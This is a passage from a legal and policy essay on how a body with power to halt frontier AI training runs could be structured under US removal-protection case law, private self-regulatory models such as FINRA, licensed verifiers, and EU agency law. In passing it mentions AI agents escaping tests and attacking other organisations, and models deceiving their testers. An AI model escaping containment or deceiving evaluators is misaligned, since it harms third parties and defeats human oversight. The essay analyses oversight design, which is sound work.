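A halt order is a binding command to a private company, with penalties for disobedience, so it closely resembles the FTC orders that the Court classed as executive. Congress therefore almost certainly could not protect the members of a federal Authority with that power from removal at will. The Authority would lose its independence, but it could still be a legal person, and its charter could limit its powers so that a president could not lawfully use it to halt a harmless model.

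Suppose the Authority halts a run by three votes to one, and the president dismisses the three who voted for the halt. The order remains in force, but the remaining member could lift it if the charter allowed her to act alone. This is plausible, because the FTC had only two of its five members by the time of the judgment. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could require a quorum, a minimum number of members present, before a commission acts. If the Authority's quorum were three, the remaining member could not lift the order. But the Authority also could not issue a new one until the Senate approved more members, so a president could disable it by dismissing any two of the four.

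If Congress included removal protection anyway and the courts struck it out, the president might end up with the Authority's power to halt developers, which Congress would never have given him directly. In earlier cases the Court struck out the protection and left the agency's powers in place. The charter could provide that the power to halt lapses if a court strikes out the protection, but then every halted developer would have a reason to challenge the protection, as the law firm Seila Law did when the consumer bureau was investigating it.

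Gorsuch's concurrence also bears on how to draft the commission's charter. A charter that expressly grants the power to stop a training run and lists two grounds for using it is more likely to survive a court challenge than one that empowers a commission to "make AI safe".

### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Court voted five to four to leave in place a lower court's order that kept Lisa Cook in office while she challenged her dismissal. Cook belongs to another commission, the seven-member board of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". On 20 August 2025, a housing official publicly accused Cook of having lied on mortgage applications before she joined the bank. Trump called for her resignation within half an hour and announced her dismissal five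 days later.

Roberts, again writing for the majority, argued that the Federal Reserve continues a historical tradition of keeping monetary policy away from politicians. In 1791 the first Congress created a national bank whose directors answered to private shareholders. Its successor, created in 1816, had 25 directors, of whom the president appointed only five. Hamilton, whose arguments also supported the day's other decision, wanted the first bank to have private directors because he feared that even the suspicion of political interference would ruin its credit.

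The Court also explained what "for cause" protection requires. Before the president makes a final decision to remove a governor, she must receive an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. She has no right to a trial or a meeting with the president, and an exchange of documents may be enough, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The cause must also be substantial. Judges will consider how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work, so that a president cannot use an old mistake as a pretext for replacing her with someone more agreeable. The Court did not decide whether the mortgage allegations would justify dismissing Cook.

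The right to respond came from the statute, because when Congress wrote it, courts already understood a fixed term with removal only "for cause" to include notice and a hearing. Justice Thomas objected that the statute mentions neither, and that American officials, Cook included, "do not own the public offices in which they serve", as The Daily Signal's *High Court Makes High-Stakes Ruling in Federal Reserve Case* reports. But an office-holder can have a right to a hearing without owning the office, just as a club may be required to hear a member before expelling her.

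An advocate of the Authority could argue that the reasons for protecting central bankers also apply to AI. A president may want cheap credit before an election even if it causes inflation later, and he may likewise want a profitable training run to continue even if it creates a danger for his successors. This is a good argument for independence, but it would probably not win in court. The majority in *Slaughter* did not ask whether independence would improve the FTC's decisions, and the majority in *Cook* relied on a tradition going back to the 1790s, while the Authority has no comparable history. Congress could try giving the halt power to the Federal Reserve, but the bank's own claim to protection would weaken as it moved further from monetary policy.

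The exception may also be fragile. Only Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases, and the other three votes for Cook came from the dissenters in *Slaughter*. Justice Barrett, who dissented in *Cook*, saw "serious tension" between the two decisions. The Congressional Research Service describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far.

### Other ways to protect the decision

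The Supreme Court left room for bodies that only investigate and inform Congress. A commission whose members the president could not fire at will might therefore be allowed to test models and publish the results. The government's own testing unit was reportedly told in June to stop publishing, an instruction that protected members could have refused. But the commission could not order a halt, and if Congress made a bad test result stop a training run automatically, a court would probably treat the result as a halt order. Compulsory testing would also be legally risky if the commission itself could punish developers who refused, because enforcing a law against companies is executive work.

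**An agency of Congress.** Congress can remove its auditor, the Comptroller General, but the president cannot. In 1985 Congress gave him the power to determine the spending cuts needed to reduce the deficit, and required the president to carry them out. The Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress cannot give executive power to an officer whom it can remove. Under the same rule, an agency of Congress could study a training run but could not halt it. Congress also could not reserve the right to halt a run by a vote of one house, because the Court struck down a similar arrangement for deportations in 1983.

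Congress could let federal judges order a halt on the grounds in the Authority's charter. Ordinary federal judges serve for life, and neither the president nor Congress can cut their pay, so they are far better protected than the members of any commission. Congress could also assign the cases to a small group of judges with technical advisers, much as it created a special court for intelligence surveillance in 1978. But judges cannot start a case themselves. The decision to sue on the government's behalf is executive, so it would rest with an attorney general whom the president can dismiss. The president could therefore stop the government from seeking a halt, though he could not overturn one that a judge had ordered. Private citizens could not easily sue instead, because a federal court requires claimants to show a concrete injury of their own, and a general fear that a model will escape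 is unlikely to qualify.

Congress might instead create a specialised tribunal whose judges have fixed terms, like those of the US Tax Court. The majority in *Slaughter* expressly left open whether such judges can have removal protection. According to the Congressional Research Service, the dissenters asked why these judges should be exempt when the majority treats judging disputes inside the executive branch as executive work. The tribunal would still need someone to bring cases.

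Article II limits how Congress may organise the federal government, but the states can divide their own executive power. They may even use executive councils, which the framers rejected for the presidency. Californians, for example, elect their attorney general separately from their governor, who cannot dismiss him. Anthropic's proposal that the attorney general ask a court for a pause therefore avoids the weakness of a similar federal plan, in which the president could dismiss the attorney general. California could also create a commission with members protected from dismissal if the state constitution allows it.

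A state has less reach, however. A developer could move a training run to Texas, although it might still want to sell the finished model to Californians. Congress can also override state law. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a Justice Department group announced in November took over the work of an earlier one that the department had set up to challenge state AI laws in court. The department cannot repeal those laws, but it can ask judges to hold that they conflict with federal law or the Constitution.

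A state commission is the closest available match to the Authority, since it could have protected members and issue binding orders. At the federal level, the best substitute is probably a protected testing body whose published results pressure an attorney general to go to court.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The body the president has created is very different. On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in a social media post, reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, and its other leaders are the chair of the FTC, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. It reports to the White House chief of staff and to Trump himself.

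The announcement cites no statute. Trump had signed an executive order on "super intelligence" five days earlier, but STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) describes it as telling agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". The Force therefore appears to rest on the president's general authority to organise his officials' work. It must coordinate federal policy, review how agencies learn of AI incidents, and report within 120 days on what role the government should play. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* notes that the administration is not presenting the Force as a conventional regulator.

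Clayton described the government's role more forcefully in October, when he said that Americans want it to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). After Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website during tests, he said, officials immediately told the company to help those affected and prevent it from happening again. The Force is also considering mandatory incident reports. But the announcement gives the Force no legal power to order companies to do anything.

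The Force's leaders have legal powers in their other jobs. Congress created the office of director of national intelligence in 2004, and that office will continue when Clayton leaves it. The FTC can investigate companies and sue them. These powers belong to the statutory offices, and leading the Force adds only access to the president. He could replace Clayton as its head, or abolish the Force, by posting again. Like the Authority, the Force has four leaders, but it has no charter from Congress, no voting rule and no halt power. It could still influence a developer that wants government contracts or fears an investigation.

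### One president or an insulated commission

The Force does make responsibility clear, because voters can blame the president who created it if it ignores a dangerous model. Roberts gives this as the main advantage of presidential control: when officials use power badly, the people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". Halting a training run may also require a choice between safety, economic growth and military advantage, and nobody can work out how much each is worth from a test report. Someone who has won an election has a better claim to make that choice than four experts do. Protecting the experts from the president would not take them out of politics either. Roberts points out that such protection tends to make a commission more dependent on Congress, which controls most commissions' budgets.

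On the other side, an election is a crude way to judge decisions about particular training runs. A voter who disapproves of halting one run may agree with the president on taxes and immigration, and a president in his second term cannot run again. Voters will also rarely hear about a dangerous run that the government allowed to continue, unless it ends in disaster. Sotomayor also argues in her dissent that some decisions should not depend on the favours that people in office owe. A president who controlled the Authority could halt a critic's model and leave a donor's equally dangerous model alone.

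The two sides are partly talking about different decisions. Elected politicians should decide how much danger the country tolerates, because that is a political question. Whether a particular model can break out of its seal is mostly a technical question, and an official who fears dismissal has a reason to answer it dishonestly. The Authority's charter tries to separate the two questions by having the legislature set the grounds and the members apply them. The separation is imperfect because a finding that safeguards are "inadequate" includes a judgement about acceptable risk. Still, the distinction supports stronger protection from dismissal for the people who do the testing than for those who decide whether to halt, and *Slaughter* leaves more room for protecting the testers.

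Hamilton's argument also gives Congress a reason to require the Authority to publish its signed record of votes and reasons on the day of each halt order. The president could still dismiss the members the next day, but the public would already know what they had found.

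## Private regulators and licensed verifiers

A president can dismiss the members of a federal commission but has no general power to dismiss the directors of a private corporation. An advocate who wants an independent Authority might therefore try to place it outside the government. American stockbrokers already answer to a private corporation, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and some influential people want a similar one for frontier AI. Others would have the government license private assessors to examine developers, but only an official could order a developer to stop.

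### A FINRA for frontier AI

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Hassabis proposed a US standards body modelled on FINRA. He stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and is now Google DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". At first, developers would voluntarily share these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, whatever country it came from and whether or not its weights were public. Developers would help write the first tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model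 to pass them. Industry would supply most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

The compulsory stage would create a legal power to stop a developer that failed the tests from offering its model to Americans. But that power would apply only to release, and the 2026 incident began in OpenAI's internal tests. Hassabis says the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the situation became serious enough, but he does not say who could order one or what would happen to a laboratory that refused.

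Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. Three days after he published, the Bloomberg reporters Eastland and Cook described a similar plan inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop it, and the new regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet done so, and it was unclear how the regulator would be funded or what it would test. The SEC would be an odd supervisor because its staff know about shares and bonds, and officials who cannot follow a dispute over a model's safeguards will tend to approve whatever the regulator decides.

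The administration does not appear to have adopted the plan. In September it settled for voluntary commitments from the companies, and it has repeatedly rejected sweeping legislation in favour of what Trump called "tremendous self-policing", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). OpenAI said the same month that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The name reported in Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) resembles that of the invented Authority, but the body's powers would be different. Unless Congress acts, it will have only the powers that its members grant it by contract, and a company that never joined could ignore it.

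### Where FINRA's power comes from

FINRA is a *self-regulatory organisation*, a private body, run or funded by an industry, that makes and enforces rules for its members under government supervision. In law it is a nonprofit corporation registered in Delaware. Brokers founded its main predecessor in 1939, a year after Congress had invited them to regulate themselves under the SEC. Its power over more than 3,000 firms works as follows:

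1. A federal statute forbids most firms to trade securities for the public unless they join a registered association, and for most of them FINRA is the only one available.
2. FINRA drafts its own rules, but most of them take effect only after the SEC has approved them. The SEC can also add, change or delete a rule.
3. FINRA's staff inspect the members. If a broker has put a pensioner's savings into shares that she could not afford to lose, a FINRA panel can fine, suspend or expel him.
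4. The broker can appeal within FINRA and then to the SEC, which considers the facts and the law afresh.
5. If the SEC upholds the penalty, the broker can go to a federal court of appeals.

FINRA can compel brokers because a statute makes membership a condition of doing business. Without that statute, an expelled broker could keep trading. To give the Authority similar power over AI developers, Congress would have to prohibit them from training frontier models unless they belonged to the Authority and obeyed its halt orders.

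### When a private body may regulate

*Delegation* is the transfer of decision-making power from one body to another. American courts are especially suspicious of it when the recipient is private. In 1935 Congress allowed the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal to agree with miners' representatives on maximum working hours that would bind all producers. The Supreme Court struck down the arrangement in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). It objected that Congress had given the power to private persons, whose interests often conflict with those of their competitors, rather than to officials, who are presumably disinterested.

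If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic controlled a standards body, it could set a security requirement that cost $2 billion to meet. The requirement might be sensible, but it would also keep out a new rival that had only $1 billion.

Congress soon passed a new statute that let the coal producers propose minimum prices, which a government commission could approve, reject or change. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 1940 because the producers worked under the commission's authority. FINRA's defenders rely on the same reasoning, since the SEC has final authority over FINRA's rules and penalties.

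The supervisor does not have to use its final authority often. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. Each quarter, a private nonprofit company estimates how much the fund will need, and the estimate helps determine what telecommunications companies must pay. If the Federal Communications Commission does nothing for 14 days, the resulting rate takes effect. Opponents called the commission a rubber stamp. The Court upheld the arrangement 6–3 because the company could only advise and the commission had full authority to reject its figures.

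A private regulator's penalty is harder to defend if it takes effect before the government reviews it. FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities, a Utah broker, through a fast procedure that would have closed the firm before the SEC could review the decision. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington ordered FINRA to wait for that review. The court thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private body could not make such a decision alone. It let the rest of FINRA's case against Alpine continue, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the dispute in 2025.

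If an agency had to review a private Authority's halt order before it took effect, a badly contained model could escape during the review. The charter could instead let the order take effect at once but lapse after 48 hours unless the agency confirmed it. A court might accept that, since a developer can resume a training run after two days, whereas an expelled broker may lose his clients for good.

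The larger difficulty is that, to be lawful, the Authority would have to be subordinate to a government agency, and the president could dismiss that agency's leaders if they refused to overturn a halt. The private form would still give the Authority's members some protection from removal. The SEC, for example, can remove a FINRA director only after a hearing, and only for reasons such as wilful abuse of authority. But because the agency could overturn the Authority's orders, the Authority would have only part of the independence its advocate wanted.

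### What the word "private" settles

Congress sometimes declares in a statute that a body it has created is not part of the government. The statute for Amtrak, the passenger railway company, contains such a clause. In the early 1990s Amtrak refused to display a political billboard by the artist Michael Lebron at Penn Station in New York. Lebron sued under the First Amendment, which protects speech from the government but not from private companies, and Amtrak relied on the clause in its defense. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not exempt Amtrak from the First Amendment by declaring it non-governmental. The Court treated Amtrak as part of the government because Congress had created it by special law to pursue public goals and the government had kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors.

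Twenty years later the same reasoning helped Amtrak. A 2008 statute had let Amtrak and a federal agency jointly write performance standards for passenger trains. Freight railways, which own most of the track Amtrak uses, complained that Congress had given a private company power over them. In *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), the Supreme Court held that Amtrak counted as part of the government for this purpose too, so the objection to private delegation did not apply.

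When the case returned to the appeals court, the court found in 2016 that the statute still violated due process, the right to fair treatment by the law, because it let Amtrak regulate companies with which it competed for use of the track. In 2018 the court struck out the clause that sent disagreements between Amtrak and the agency to a binding arbitrator, and upheld the rest of the statute. Without that clause, the agency could veto any standard. Amtrak's public status therefore did not excuse its conflict of interest, and the remedy was again to give a disinterested official the final decision.

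Of the bodies in these cases, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) most resembles the Authority. Congress created it in 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, to inspect and discipline the firms that audit public companies. It is a nonprofit corporation and, by statute, not a government agency. The SEC appoints its five members. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), both sides agreed that the board was nevertheless part of the government for constitutional purposes and that its members were federal officers. The Supreme Court struck down part of the members' protection from removal and left the board otherwise intact.

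Incorporation alone does not take a body such as the Authority outside the Constitution. If Congress creates the Authority and an official appoints its members, judges will probably treat them as officers regardless of their title in the charter. If the developers choose the members instead, the Authority has a better claim to be private, but it needs close government supervision and the public has more reason to distrust it.

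### Is FINRA itself constitutional?

FINRA has long seemed clearly private. Congress did not create it, and the government does not appoint its governors. In the PCAOB case, the Supreme Court contrasted the accounting board with the securities industry's private self-regulatory organisations.

Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that there can be no FINRA for AI because "the presidency can't be privatized". He is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market group that made the same argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. On his account, FINRA enforces federal law, so the people who write its rules, inspect its members and bring its cases use executive power, but nobody has appointed them in the way the Appointments Clause requires for officers who do such work.

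One reply is that the officials who use the government's power are the SEC's commissioners, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. They approve FINRA's rules and can reverse its penalties, so FINRA only prepares decisions for them. Morgan could answer that most disciplinary cases end in a settlement, and that a broker who gives in to a FINRA investigator has been coerced under federal law without any commissioner knowing about the case. *Slaughter* supports this answer, because the majority classed investigating companies and ordering them to comply as executive work. But that case concerned an agency everyone agreed was public, and did not decide when a private body's work counts as the government's.

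Judges may also hesitate to undo FINRA's role because appeals courts have upheld its predecessor's since the 1950s and the whole securities industry depends on the system. A new AI regulator would have no such history, so a court might accept Morgan's objection to it even if FINRA survives.

His conclusion is still too strong. The objection does not apply to the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, in which the standards body would have no legal power over anyone. Congress could also answer it at the compulsory stage by letting the head of a department appoint the board, as the SEC does for the PCAOB, though this would increase presidential influence.

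Morgan also complains that FINRA denies its members the full protection of the Bill of Rights. Because courts treat FINRA as private, for example, a broker generally cannot invoke the constitutional right against self-incrimination when its investigators question him, and FINRA can bar him from the industry for refusing to answer. An engineer at a frontier developer could find herself in the same position under a private AI regulator. People who want a strong regulator may see this as an advantage, but weaker constitutional protection is an uncomfortable reason to prefer a private one.

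### Licensed verifiers in California

An assessor who only reports her findings raises fewer constitutional problems than a private regulator, because an official decides how to act on the report. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. These bodies would compete on price, methods and technical standards. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. Ball worked at Fathom, an organisation that later sponsored SB 813, a Californian bill on the subject.

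A June 2026 draft of the bill, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses, would have created a seven-member state commission to write safety standards for auditors to apply. The governor would have appointed five of the members, including two from AI businesses, an academic and a workers' representative. Amendments in August removed both the commission and the standards, a change that the software industry group BSA welcomed.

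The governor signed what remained of the bill on 9 September. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for designating *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), private assessors the government has approved to judge AI systems or developers. It must also set procedures for suspending them. An IVO may be a company, a university or an individual.

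Developers do not have to hire an assessor. If someone sues a developer over harm from its system, the court can consider a suitable audit, but the audit does not decide the case. This is much weaker than the legal protection Ball proposed, so developers have less reason to volunteer. Careful developers might still do so to reassure customers or insurers, but the reckless can avoid audits altogether. The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Neither measure lets an assessor stop a training run.

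### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, is a bill that would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer would need an IVO if, over three years, it had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Because the test includes revenue, a laboratory that had spent $20 billion but sold almost nothing could be exempt, even if its model were dangerous.

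A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. An IVO would report to the Under Secretary at least every six months, and the developer would have 14 days after receiving a report to explain how it would fix any problems. The developer would also have to give the IVO timely access to the staff, systems and unredacted records it needed, and refusing could cost the developer up to $1 million a day.

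If an IVO concluded that a model in training threatened an imminent catastrophe, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, but only the Secretary could order a stop. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary first but could ignore the advice. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

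The bill therefore makes the evidence fairly independent but leaves the decision to one person whom the president can dismiss. An advocate who accepts premise 1 of the argument for the Authority should find that unsatisfactory. In the bill's favour, the IVO's warning would be in writing, and state attorneys general who had asked for such warnings would see it. A Secretary who ignored one would take a considerable political risk. But the attorneys general could not order a stop themselves.

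The IVO's own task is also more political than it looks, because it has to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. An engineer can estimate the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, but has no special expertise in judging whether a faster cancer treatment is worth that risk.

The bill has made little progress. It went to committee in July, and in September its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a November hearing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By December its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it and might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The original would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in areas such as auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's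 version would reportedly override only weaker state laws. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses.

### Who controls the verifier?

The four arrangements give different people influence over the private body:

| | Who appoints or approves it? | Who pays? | Who can overrule it? | Who can dismiss it? |
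|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Members elect some governors, and the board chooses others | Member firms | The SEC, then the courts | The SEC can remove governors for cause or withdraw FINRA's registration |
| Hassabis's standards body | Not specified | Mostly the industry | Not specified, though the government would oversee it | Not specified |
| IVO under SB 813 | The Government Operations Agency designates it, and a developer may hire it | The developer | Nobody needs to, because its findings do not bind anyone | The agency can end its designation |
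| IVO under the FRONTIER Act | The Under Secretary licenses it, and the developer hires it | The developer | The Secretary decides whether to act on its warning | The Under Secretary can revoke its licence |

In both licensing schemes, the company being assessed is the assessor's customer. Nguyen and colleagues compare this kind of industry funding with how banks paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies rated bundles of mortgages for the banks that were selling them, and a bank that disliked one agency's opinion could try another. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

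SB 813 forbids an IVO to accept a fee that depends on its findings. This bars a developer from paying extra for a favorable report, but an assessor may still soften a report to keep a client. If a developer pays $5 million a year and can hire someone else next year, the assessor knows that an unfavorable report could lose it the contract, even if nobody says so.

The FRONTIER Act goes further by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if the models it verified turn out to have lacked adequate protection, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives IVOs a strong reason to look for problems, but it may also lead them to recommend every precaution they can think of so that they can later say they warned the developer. Developers may then miss the important warnings among the rest. The bill weakens another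 incentive by protecting licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes. Only people who suffer death or serious physical injury, or their representatives, could sue, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct.

A better solution is to have developers fund their assessors but not choose them. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this approach in Gujarat, India, in a study published in 2013. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution. Checking assessors' work would be harder in AI, because a model's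 ability to deceive its testers is harder to measure than smoke. But the Under Secretary could still assign IVOs at random and pay them from a levy on developers.

Nguyen and colleagues propose a different separation, between three kinds of work. Funders outside the AI industry would pay for writing the standards that define a "safe" model. The industry would pay for shared testing equipment and software. Institutions with a record of public service, such as the research organisation RAND for national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology for civil rights, would carry out the evaluations. This would stop developers from paying for the standards they have to meet. The proposal leaves open who the outside funders would be. Congress could cut the budget after an unwelcome standard, and a foundation would face public questions about where its wealth came from.

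Access is their second concern. Developers currently choose when to show evaluators a model, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. A developer could respond to a harsh report by offering less access next time. Nguyen and colleagues want agreements that commit a developer to several years of funding and access, including to systems it uses only internally, so that it cannot quietly withdraw either. Such contracts could start without waiting for Congress, but the FRONTIER Act's approach is stronger because a developer cannot avoid a statutory duty by declining to sign.

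Nguyen and colleagues also doubt that a board's composition can protect its independence. FINRA requires public governors to outnumber industry ones, but a public governor may acquire new conflicts of interest after her appointment, for instance if she hopes to work for a laboratory when her term ends. Nguyen and colleagues call this gradual change "composition drift". They recommend rules on conflicts of interest and stable, well-supported careers, so that evaluators do not treat the job as a step towards one at a developer. They would also reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest organisations, because people in Brussels or Tokyo have little reason to trust an American body that American companies fund. Foreign members would make it harder for the companies to dominate the board, but would also complicate the handling of secret findings. A test that shows how a model breaks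 into a power grid is useful to an attacker, so the board would have to decide which members could read the results.

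## European, British and treaty bodies

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a frontier model's sale in the EU and fine its developer, powers that American bills only propose. In law, the EU's "AI Office" is a name for some of the Commission's work, although journalists often attribute these powers to the Office and its name suggests a European version of the Authority.

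### The AI Office and the Commission

The Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office in January 2024 inside one of its own departments. The AI Act, adopted later that year, describes the Office as a function of the Commission and provides that any mention of the Office means the Commission. The Commission is not a separate legal person either, because the treaties give legal personality to the Union as a whole. If the Commission wrongly restricted a model and the developer lost money, the developer would ask the EU's courts to annul the decision, but any compensation would come from the Union.

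An official in the European Commission's AI Office may question a developer, test its model and draft a decision. The power to fine belongs to the 27 commissioners, one from each member state, who can decide by majority. The treaties forbid them to take instructions from any government. The European Parliament can dismiss all of them together by a two-thirds vote, and the Commission's president can make any one of them resign. The director of the AI Office is an official with much less protection, because the Commission can move her to another job.

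The Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate its model, and require it to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a danger but cannot issue orders. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

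So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information to the providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it turned to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. The commissioner for digital technology, Henna Virkkunen, convened the scientific panel on 9 October. On the panel's advice, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, use of outside evaluators and monitoring of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

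Several news outlets called this an investigation. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings to begin that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. A Commission official told the press that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave the attack on Hugging Face as an example.

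The act's wording gives this reading some support, because it requires developers of the riskiest models to reduce risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell such models in Europe. But a company places a model on the market by offering it to someone, and a model that breaks out of a test hasn't been offered to anyone. The Commission therefore seems to have a better case for fining a developer over poor risk management than for ordering the withdrawal of a model that Europeans cannot buy. Even if the courts accept the official's reading in full, the Commission could act only after an escape, whereas the Authority could have halted the run beforehand.

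The Commission also has other interests to consider. It negotiates trade agreements for the whole EU, and Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could increase tension with President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. In September 2025 the Commission postponed a competition fine on Google after its trade commissioner reportedly objected, then imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. Although twenty-seven commissioners are harder to bribe than one official, they have to weigh the danger of a model against the risk of tariffs on European cars, which a body with no other responsibilities would not have to do.

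### Could the EU create a separate agency?

In 2023 the European Parliament voted for an AI Office that would be an independent body with legal personality, mainly to coordinate national regulators. The final AI Act placed the Office inside the Commission instead. The EU already has dozens of separate agencies, so it could create another for AI. It is harder to say what such an agency may decide. The case law on that question begins with Meroni v High Authority, a 1958 judgment in a dispute about scrap metal levies.

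In the 1950s the High Authority, the Commission's forerunner for coal and steel, ran a scheme in which steelmakers paid a levy to subsidise imported scrap. It left two private bodies in Brussels to work out what each steelmaker owed. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, received a bill for about 55 million lire and could not find out how it had been calculated. In *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), the EU's Court of Justice annulled the demand. The Court said an institution may delegate "clearly defined executive powers" whose use it can supervise, but not discretion wide enough to let the recipient make policy. With that much discretion, the recipient's choices would replace those of the institution that the treaty had made responsible.

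On a strict reading of *Meroni*, an AI agency could do little more than apply fixed criteria. It might check whether a developer had filed its safety report on time, but could hardly judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate.

The Court loosened the rule in 2014. After the financial crisis, the EU had given its securities agency, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an emergency power to ban *short selling*, in which a trader sells borrowed shares hoping to buy them back for less. The United Kingdom, then a member state, argued that this gave ESMA far too much discretion. ESMA would have to judge, without a formula, when the stability of the financial system was under threat.

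The Court upheld the power in *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council*. It pointed out that ESMA was a public agency subject to judicial review, unlike the two bodies in *Meroni*. The power was also limited to cases where a threat to markets or financial stability had cross-border effects and national regulators had failed to deal with it. ESMA had to consult other bodies first, and its bans expired after three months unless it renewed them.

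An EU version of the Authority could probably satisfy these conditions. Its two grounds for a halt are about as precise as a threat to financial stability. The legislature could add a list of dangerous capabilities, a duty to consult the scientific panel, and an expiry date for each order. The agency could then halt a run at a particular company, but it could not decide how much danger Europeans should tolerate. Roughly this division between political and technical questions makes sense for any such body, and in the EU *Meroni* requires part of it.

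A later case suggests that the Court has not relaxed the rule as much as the ESMA judgment implies. In 2017 the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency for failing banks, arranged the sale of Spain's Banco Popular to a rival for €1. In 2024 the Court held that the Board's scheme had become binding only because the Commission, which has 24 hours to object to such schemes, endorsed it the same day. The Board weighs the interests of shareholders, taxpayers and other banks, and the Court relied on *Meroni* to leave responsibility for those choices with the Commission.

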